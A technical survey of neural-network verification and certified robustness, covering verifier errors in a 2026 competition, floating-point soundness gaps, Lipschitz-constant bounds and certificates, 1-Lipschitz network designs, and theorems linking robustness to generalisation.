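Verifiers are large programs and contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, many of them because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

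These counts probably miss some false proofs. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers accept the violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. For example, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, though it may be better at transformers. The transformer benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not expose false proofs.

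Some benchmarks have answers known in advance. One consists of 3-SAT problems translated into networks, half with a solution and half without. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on SoundnessBench.

A more thorough remedy is a *proof certificate*, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. For the claim that network C's output stays below 2 in the ball around 0.2, the certificate would list the two cases for h₂ and a short calculation for each showing that y is at most 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole ball and that the arithmetic is right. It does not rely on how the verifier chose the split, so a bug in the search cannot lead it to accept a false proof. Certificates can be very large, because they need an entry for every case and hard queries can have millions.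 Ladner and colleagues name certificates for all "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

### Real numbers and floating point

A correct proof can still describe a slightly different network from the one in use, because most proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) − 1000 is 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but (1000 − 1000) + 4 is 4. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

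*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this gap can be serious by constructing networks that behave normally under one kind of arithmetic and misclassify almost every image under another. The paper tested several well-known verifiers, including versions of CROWN, and all of them missed some of the hidden behaviour. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues proved correct has the same general problem, since its specification also assumes real numbers.

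These networks were built to deceive, whereas in a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores very little, so the main risk is at inputs where the requirement only just holds. A developer can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter requirement, such as a margin that stays above a small positive number instead of above zero. This does not protect against tampering, because a hidden mechanism can turn a tiny rounding difference into an arbitrarily large change in the output.

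Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove that a network met a requirement while another received credit for showing that it didn't. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must meet its limits exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result against another tool's proof.

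A verifier can also account for rounding. If the deployed network always performs its operations in the same known order and precision, bound propagation can follow that order, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the resulting interval contains the computed output. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or changes, and the authors suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as an alternative. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor, but by the same argument its bounds cover the deployed network only if the order of operations matches. A new chip or software library could therefore invalidate this kind of proof even if the weights stay the same.

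## Lipschitz bounds, computed after training or built in

An upper bound L on a network's Lipschitz constant gives a sensitivity bound for all pairs of inputs at once, whereas verifiers can prove such bounds only for small networks or small regions. L also gives a proof of local safety. Within ε of a training input, the output can change by at most Lε, so a network whose error at every training input is at most η is locally safe with

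δ = Lε + η.

Checking all 60,000 MNIST training images this way takes only one run of the network per image. But the result can be weak. Network A has L = 5 and no error at its training inputs, so for ε = 0.1 the formula guarantees local safety only with δ = 0.5, although A is locally safe with δ = 0.

### The margin certificate

For a classifier, L and the margin together give a radius within which the class cannot change. If both inputs and scores use the L2 norm and the margin at x is M, that radius is

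r = M / (√2 · L).

To prove this, let j be the class with the highest score at x and i any other class. Let x′ be an input at distance d from x, and let a and b be the changes in the scores of classes j and i from x to x′.

1. By the definition of L, the whole list of scores moves by at most Ld, so √(a² + b²) ≤ Ld.
2. The lead of j over i changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the size of this change is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), and therefore at most √2 · Ld.
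3. The lead at x is at least M. If d is less than r, then √2 · Ld is less than M, so the lead stays positive and j still beats i.

The factor is √2 (2 under L∞) because, in the worst case, one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. For the two-pixel image (0.7, 0.3), the formula gives a radius of 0.2, although the nearest image with equal pixels is 0.28 away. As under L∞, bounding the difference between the two scores makes the radius equal to the distance.

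Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, because the proof doesn't use the right answer. The constant network B has L = 0, so its certified radius is unlimited even at x = 0.8, where it predicts the wrong class. Certifying correctness would require the right answer for each new input, which a system in use doesn't have.

### How a loose bound weakens the certificate

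Network A has a single output and predicts class 1 when that output is at least 0.5. Because there is only one score, the certified radius does not include the factor √2. It is the distance between the output and 0.5, divided by L. At x = 0.2 the output is 0, so the radius is 0.5/L.

The quickest way to bound L from above is to multiply the layers' constants, because each layer can stretch a change by at most its constant. The constant of a linear layer is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. Network A's first layer multiplies x by 5 for each of two units, so its norm is 5√2. The ReLUs have a constant of 1. The last layer subtracts one unit from the other, so its norm is √2. The product is 10, twice the true constant. The network could reach 10 only if the two units changed in opposite directions, but both rise with x.

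| Bound used at x = 0.2 | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 10 | 0.05 |
| True global constant | 5 | 0.1 |
| Local constant within 0.2 of x | 0 | 0.2 |
| Real distance to the border | | 0.3 |

Even the true constant certifies only a third of the real distance, because it allows for a slope of 5 starting at x = 0.2, while the output stays flat until 0.4. A local constant reflects the flat part, but its guarantee ends at the edge of the region it covers. Extending the region past 0.4 includes the slope, which raises the constant to 5 and reduces the radius back to 0.1.

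The network ReLU(x) removes the gap. It outputs x itself, predicts the same class as A for every input and has L = 1. At 0.2 its output is 0.3 below the threshold, so the certified radius is 0.3, which is the real distance. Leino and colleagues prove a more general result: if local constants certify a classifier's predictions on a finite set of points, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them all. Its score grows steadily with distance from the border. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier. The gentler slope also reduces local safety, since the output at 0.2 is now 0.2 away from the label.

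The product of layer norms is practically useless for ordinary image networks. Leino and colleagues calculated a product of around ten million for a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. With a margin of 10, that certifies a radius of less than a millionth, while changing one colour value by one step on the usual 256-level scale moves the image by 0.004. They also searched for steep places around the test images and found an average local constant of about 96.

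### Better bounds for an ordinary network

Tighter methods use the fact that a ReLU passes on some fraction, between 0 and 1, of any change in its input. If x changes by Δ, the inputs to network A's two units both change by 5Δ, so its output changes by

5Δ · (s₁ − s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the fractions for the two units. This is never larger than 5Δ, so the bound is 5, the true constant. *LipSDP* applies this reasoning to all units of a network. Finding the worst combination of fractions exactly would take too long, so LipSDP solves an easier problem, a semidefinite program, whose answer is never below the true constant.

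*FastLip* computes local bounds by using interval bound propagation to find the units that cannot switch on or off within a ball. Units that are always off pass on none of a change in their input, units that are always on pass on all of it, and the rest may pass on any fraction. In the ball of radius 0.1 around 0.2, both of A's units are always off, so the local bound is 0.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, introduce LipMIP, which calculates the constant exactly. A ReLU network with one output consists of linear pieces, and its constant is the steepest slope among them. Network A's pieces have slopes of 0, 5 and 0, so its constant is 5. The on/off states of the units determine the slope, so LipMIP searches these states with a mixed-integer programming solver, much as a verifier searches for counterexamples. It handles the L1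 and L∞ norms, and *LipBaB* (2021) gives an exact method for any p-norm.

Standard software can miscalculate the slope of a ReLU network. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But standard software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all ReLU networks are free of this problem.

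They also prove that, under a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of the true constant that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. The proof covers the L1 and L∞ norms. As with verification, this result concerns the worst case, so they measured the errors on two small trained networks. The first had 60 hidden units and classified handwritten digits as 1 or 7, and they calculated its constant over L∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second had 70 hidden units and used artificial data with ten inputs, and they calculated its constant over the whole domain.

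| Method | Result | Error, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 s |

FastLip's bound was the tightest of the three upper bounds in the small balls, where many units cannot switch, but much looser over the whole domain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP because it is a method for global L2 constants. LipMIP took over a minute on a network with 60 hidden units, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

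The errors of the faster methods also grew during training, so a change in an estimate may not reflect a change in the network's Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact constants on artificial data and found that training with the common penalty on large weights gave a higher constant than training with no penalty. Training on FGSM images gave the lowest.

### CLEVER and estimates that are too low

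The CLEVER method works for large networks because it only samples slopes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the following steps for an image and a rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and calculate the slope of the difference between the two scores at each point.
2. Keep only the steepest slope.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
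4. Fit a distribution to the 500 steepest slopes and take its upper limit as the estimate of the local constant.
5. Divide the lead of the predicted class by this estimate.

The fourth step uses extreme value theory. If the largest values of many samples follow a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The method uses the family with an upper limit, because the slopes of a Lipschitz function also have one. It can then estimate a maximum slope that no sampled point reached.

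The score is meant to be a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Weng and colleagues compared it with the L2 distance of adversarial examples that an attack had found on three ImageNet networks. A score above that distance is wrong, because the attack found an adversarial example within the claimed radius. This happened for at most 4% of images on two of the networks, but for 15 to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. They point out that these scores were too high by fairly small amounts.

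Underestimating L is more serious than overestimating it, as Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. If L is too high, the certified radius is only smaller than it could be. If L is 37% too low, as in Jordan and Dimakis's test on digits, the radius is 59% too large and may contain counterexamples. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* divides existing methods into those that scale and those with a valid guarantee, and finds none that do both. Its own method has a guarantee that also covers rounding errors, which LipMIP does not account for, but it doesn't scale either.

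Goodfellow (2018) writes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The paper's counterexample is a vulnerable network that first rounds each pixel, which also misleads gradient-based attacks. CLEVER samples only zero slopes and so treats the network as constant. CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, and rounding is not Lipschitz, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes it Lipschitz, and nearly all samples still miss the ramps and have zero slope.

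Network C illustrates the same weakness. If its spike were a million times narrower, its true Lipschitz constant would be a billion, but CLEVER's 512,000 random points in the ball around 0.2 would have only about a 0.5% chance of hitting the spike even once. If they all missed, every slope CLEVER measured would be zero.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses the scores before softmax, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and that its many random sample points are likely to fall outside a small flat area around the image. It treats rounding layers as a separate case. Using pre-softmax scores and many sample points makes a large error less likely on ordinary networks, but CLEVER's result is still an estimate.

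Even the product of layer norms can be too low if the norms are estimates. Power iteration approaches the true norm from below, so stopping it early inflates the certified radius. Some of the flawed certifiers that Tobler and colleagues examined rely on this method. In one of their demonstrations, as Brau and colleagues report, a certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early does not inflate the radius.

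### Building networks with L = 1

A designer can fix L before training instead of measuring it afterward. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. *LiST* (2026) describes L = 1 as the usual choice for certified networks. The value 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both L and the margin by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged.

Layers that merely shrink everything would also satisfy the limit, but they waste it. If each of 30 layers shrinks differences by a tenth, the network as a whole shrinks them to 4% of their size, and the margins become tiny. Designers therefore prefer *orthogonal* weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. With orthogonal layers, the product of layer norms is also much closer to the true constant. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain them:

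- **Penalties.** The loss function includes a term that grows as a weight matrix W departs from orthogonality, such as the squared size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. This is simple, but the layers end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 30 layers can stretch differences by 1%, L could be as high as 1.35, so the designer still has to calculate a bound.
- **Reparameterized layers.** Training adjusts a matrix of free numbers θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, this gives a rotation by an angle t that depends on θ, so any change to θ just gives another rotation. The formula adds computation to every training step.
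- **Optimization on the manifold.** The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by a small rotation, so they never leave the set (or *manifold*) of orthogonal matrices. For the two-by-two layer, training would adjust the angle directly.

Penalizing the Lipschitz constant during training can reduce accuracy. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), adding this penalty lowered held-out accuracy from 78.97% to 76.31% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.20% to 65.19% on Imagenette-160, a set of small photographs, but raised it from 98.24% to 98.36% on MNIST.

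The functions between the linear layers matter too. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which erases some differences between inputs. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort small groups of numbers or take absolute values, which preserves more of these differences. Leino and colleagues found that sorting pairs gave substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem for the L∞ norm showing that 1-Lipschitz networks that use sorting can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired.

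### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, which makes its certified radii correct but too small to be useful. A large margin is also little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to change its predicted class. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

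The training loss therefore has to reward margins. For L = 1, certifying a radius ε takes a margin of √2 · ε, so one option is the hinge loss

max(0, √2 · ε − M),

where M is now the lead of the correct class and is negative if the prediction is wrong. For a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the loss falls to zero once M reaches 0.2. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before the usual loss calculation, so that the network has to win by at least that much. Dividing the scores by a larger "temperature" in this loss raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

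Other losses vary how much weight training gives to different images or classes. Leino and colleagues treat their "not robust here" output as an extra class that is never the right answer, so training penalises every prediction that lacks a certificate. A loss called EMMA sets the offset for each image according to its strongest rival class. BRONet, a 2025 network, is trained with a loss that gives less reward for images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

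### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled 1-Lipschitz networks up to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. The method optimises on the manifold of orthogonal matrices and saves computation by approximating each small rotation with the first few terms of a series. For a two-by-two rotation by 0.01 radians, stopping after the squared term changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors add up over many updates, so the method restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the training data.

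LipNeXt must also combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Image networks usually do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapping around, preserves all distances only if it has just one non-zero weight, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

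The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Network | Held-out accuracy | Certified, 0.14 | Certified, 0.28 | Certified, 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
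| BRONet, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% at the smallest radius. The best network's held-out accuracy is now 92.7%, two points below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for ordinary training. But held-out and certified accuracy do not always rise together. Among networks trained without generated images, AOL has the lowest held-out accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised held-out accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this decline to the small training set, and adding images from a generative model overcame it.

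On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius:

| Network | Radius | Held-out accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Training for the larger radius cost LipNeXt 16 points of held-out accuracy, and even then it certified fewer than a quarter of the images.

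These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if all of them change equally, an L2 radius of 0.14 allows each to change by only about 0.65 of a step on the 0–255 scale. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 in RobustBench's main category reaches an L2 distance of 1.74, twelve times as far. LipNeXt's 81.7% is therefore not comparable to the leading RobustBench network's 73.71%, which covers much larger changes but is not proven.

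Certified accuracy can also be well below true robust accuracy, because L is an upper bound and the worst case it allows may never occur. For the 2021 network, accuracy under a PGD search at the same radius was 69.2%, so true robust accuracy is between the certified 58.4% and 69.2%. The steepest slope that Leino and colleagues found was about 70% of their upper bound. If that slope were the true Lipschitz constant, using it for certification would have given a certified accuracy of 64%.

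The main advantage of certifying with a Lipschitz bound is speed. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took over ten hours. A system can therefore calculate a certificate for every input it receives. However, the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt's use of low-precision numbers makes its constant depend on rounding throughout the system.

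### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The best certified image networks avoid attention, the mechanism that lets each part of a transformer's input draw on the others. An attention layer takes a sequence of *tokens*, each a list of numbers, and calculates a weighted average of all the tokens for each one. It computes the weights by applying softmax to products of tokens. The weights therefore depend on the input, unlike a linear layer's fixed weights, and the layer then multiplies them by the input again.

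Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let the first token be s and the second K, with all trained weights equal to 1. The output for the first token is

(1 − w) · s + w · K, where w = 1 / (1 + exp(s² − sK)).

At s = 0, both tokens get a weight of one half and the output is K/2. A small increase in s raises w at a rate of K/4, and each unit of w adds K to the output. Together with the direct effect of s, the slope is

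K²/4 + 1/2.

This is 25.5 for K = 10 and 2,500.5 for K = 100. Since K can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant covers all inputs. If the tokens stay within a fixed range, the layer has a finite constant, just as x² does between 0 and 1, but the layer's constant can be very large.

One remedy replaces the product of two tokens with minus the square of the distance between them. In the example with K = 10, the second token then gets almost zero weight when s is near 0, so it no longer raises the output. This kind of attention has a global Lipschitz constant, but the known bound on it gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another approach rescales the attention scores during training.

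*LipsFormer* replaces every part of the transformer that could break the Lipschitz bound, including attention and layer normalization. Layer normalization divides each token by the spread of its values, so it can amplify a change without limit when the spread is close to zero. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and designs like these serve mainly to make training more stable.

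Text adds a further difficulty because words have no natural L2 distance. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz method that measures distance in edits to the text and certifies, in one run of the network, how many edits cannot change its answer. However, deleting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a certificate for even one edit may guarantee the same answer for two sentences that need different ones.

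## Theorems that connect nearness to training data with accuracy

If most new inputs fall close to a training input with the same label, a locally safe network should get most of them right. Xu and Mannor (2010) proved a formal version of this idea in *Robustness and Generalization*.

### A bound based on cells

Xu and Mannor divide the set of all possible examples into K cells, without looking at the training data. An example is an input together with its label, so a designer can give every cell a single label. Training is *robust* in their sense if the trained network's loss on a training example differs by at most g from its loss on any other possible example in the same cell. If all examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with 95% confidence

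average loss on new examples ≤ average training loss + g + B · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln 20) / n),

where n is the number of training examples and B is the highest possible loss. The proof turns the training average into the average over new examples in two steps:

1. Replace the loss on each training example with the average loss in its cell. This changes each term by at most g.
2. Replace the share of training examples in each cell with the cell's true probability. The shares differ from the probabilities by chance, and with 95% confidence the differences add up to no more than the square root. Each unit of difference can change the average by at most B.

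Suppose that inputs in the same cell are within ε of each other, and that the loss is the distance between output and label. Local safety then implies that all losses in any cell with a training example lie between 0 and δ, so g is at most δ.

In the single-input task, cells 0.1 wide and two labels give K = 20. Suppose network A was trained on 1,000 random inputs, and the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Network A makes no mistakes, so g = 0, and the bound limits its error to 18%. With 100,000 training inputs, the limit would be 1.8%.

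For network C, the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 contains the spike, so g = 1. This makes the bound greater than 1, so it places no limit on C's error, although C is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs. Xu and Mannor also prove a version that allows some training examples to break the condition and adds the fraction that do to the bound. About a tenth of the training inputs are in the cell with the spike, so this version limits C's error to about 28%.

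### Why the bound is empty for images

For MNIST, using cells 0.1 wide divides the range of each of the 784 pixels into ten. With ten labels, K is 10⁷⁸⁵. For 60,000 training images, the last term of the bound is then about 10³⁹⁰, while the error can't exceed 1.

Larger cells don't solve the problem. The last term stays below 1 only if K is below about 43,000, or 4,300 cells for each label. That is only enough to halve the brightness range of each of 12 pixels, leaving the other 772 undivided. Images in the same cell could then look completely different, so local safety would no longer limit g.

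Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, use the fact that real data occupy very few of the cells. If T is the number of cells that contain a training example, they replace the last term with

B · (2.41 · √(T · ln(40K) / n) + 2T · ln(40K) / n)

at 95% confidence. K now appears only inside a logarithm, which is an enormous improvement, but not enough for raw pixels. With K = 10⁷⁸⁵, the logarithm is about 1,800. Even if all the training images of each digit shared one cell, so that T = 10, the term would be 1.9.

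Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser cells. When they projected images onto three random directions, fewer than 30 of 100 cells contained training images. In such cases, the older term can be smaller than the new one. With 20 of 100 cells occupied, for example, the older term is 0.05 and the new one is 0.13. A larger problem is that very different images can share a cell after projection, so g may be close to 1. In their experiments, they compared the numbers of cells but didn't measure g.

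### Worst cases and averages within cells

In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) argue that g is itself a problem. If the loss is 0 or 1, g equals 1 as soon as one cell contains both a right and a wrong prediction. When classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so the bound can be uninformative for it no matter how many training examples there are. They claim this for every division of the overlap into finitely many cells. That claim is too strong, because g would be 0 if one cell held exactly the wrong predictions and another the right ones. But nobody could choose such cells without already knowing which predictions are wrong.

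They replace g with quantities that they calculate for each cell and then average, weighted by the number of training examples in the cell. One version uses the largest change in loss within a cell, another uses the average change, and a third replaces both the training loss and g with the average loss in each cell. They tested these on 20 ImageNet networks, with 10,000 cells. The table shows the results for three of the networks:

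| Network | Held-out error | Earlier bound | Largest change | Average change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2% | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| ResNet50 V2 | 19.1% | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 15.9% | 1.35 | 1.34 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Using the largest change hardly helps, because an average cell holds 128 training images and one mistake on any input in the cell makes the largest change 1. The two bounds based on averages are informative, meaning below 1, for all 20 networks because they don't depend on the worst case. But local safety is about the worst case, and a rare violation has almost no effect on an average. For network C, the average change adds only about 0.001 to the bound, which is close to C's true error but doesn't measure the height of the spike.

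The bounds also need held-out data. Than and colleagues estimated the averages from 50,000 validation images. The same images give a direct estimate of the error, accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, so the bounds add little for anyone who wants to know a network's accuracy.

Xu and Mannor prove that a training method generalises if and only if it is *weakly robust*. A method generalises if, as the training set grows, its loss on new examples exceeds its training loss by no more than a vanishing amount. Weak robustness compares the average loss on the training set with the average loss on nearly all possible test sets of the same size, and its definition contains no distances or balls. The theorem therefore does not show that generalising requires local safety. For example, network C can come from a training method that generalises, even though C is not locally safe for any δ below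 1.

### Classes that lie apart

Other theorems concern whether the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any such distribution there is a classifier that labels every input correctly, gives the same label throughout the ball of radius r around it, and has scores with a local Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

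With two classes, the proof uses the score

s(x) = (distance from x to class 0 − distance from x to class 1) / 2r,

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest possible input. The classifier predicts class 1 if s(x) is positive. An input of class 1 has distance 0 to its own class and at least 2r to the other, so its score is at least 1. Moving the input by t changes each distance by at most t and the score by at most t/r. The score therefore stays positive until the input has moved by at least r. The same argument works for class 0 with the signs reversed.

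In the single-input task, inputs such as 0.499 and 0.501 have different labels, so r is 0. If no inputs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, r would be 0.1. Across this gap, s would rise in a straight line from −1 to 1, just as network A's output rises from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues measured L∞ distances in four image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of ImageNet's classes. The table compares the smallest distances between images of different classes with the radius that researchers usually test:

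| Images | Usual ε | Two training images | A test and a training image | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every dataset, the usual ε is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes, so the balls of radius ε around those images don't overlap. The researchers first had to remove a few images. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of the 73,257 images, one that was very noisy and two copies of another image with different labels.

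They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data and that any conflict comes from current training methods. The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists, but its score s requires the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody can calculate. Using only the training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the theorem guarantees nothing about how that classifier performs on new images. Also, the measured distances are only between images of different classes. A test image can be far from all training images of other classes and equally far from those of its own class, in which case local safety doesn't constrain the network's answer.

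Learning a robust classifier can also take more data than learning an accurate one. For linear classifiers on separated classes, *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves a lower bound on the error of robust classifiers that grows with the number of dimensions d. The number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy in this setting does not depend on d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

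### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which more data would not help. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

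With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average to −0.03y, and the same rule is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

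Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task with ordinary error e has robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The 99% case shows where the limit comes from. The strong feature disagrees with the label in 5% of examples. A classifier that is wrong on at most 1% of all examples can be wrong on at most a fifth of these. Now the attacker takes the other 95%, in which the strong feature is right, and shifts the weak features to match the opposite label. The altered inputs look exactly like the 5% of examples in which the strong feature is wrong. On real examples of that kind, the classifier has to trust the weak features at least four times out of five, so it gets at most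 a fifth of the altered inputs right. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (A full proof also has to count the altered inputs from the remaining 5%, but they don't raise the limit.)

The two theorems differ in what they assume about the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution in this task is not r-separated for any positive r. Normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so both classes can produce the same input. Yang and colleagues regard their distance measurements as evidence that the classes in real image data are r-separated.

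That evidence is weaker than it looks, because samples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 60,000 examples and d = 10,000, the two closest examples with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart in L∞ distance, about 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Random differences in thousands of features keep any two examples far apart, even though the classes overlap completely. Large distances between examples in a sample are therefore compatible with both theorems.

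People still recognise images after changes of size ε, which is a better reason to expect separation. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks. Like the classifier that scores 95%, people may rely only on strong features, while networks gain the last few points of accuracy from weak features that an attacker can reverse.

### The law of robustness

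The size of the network may also limit how smooth it can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average squared error that even the best predictor would make because the labels are partly random. If a function's average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − e, then with high probability its L2 Lipschitz constant is at least of order

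(e/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem has three conditions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
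- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero.

The main idea of the proof is a count. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random.

1. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot often be close to +1 and also often be close to −1. By isoperimetry, at least one of these has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The probability that this one function fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
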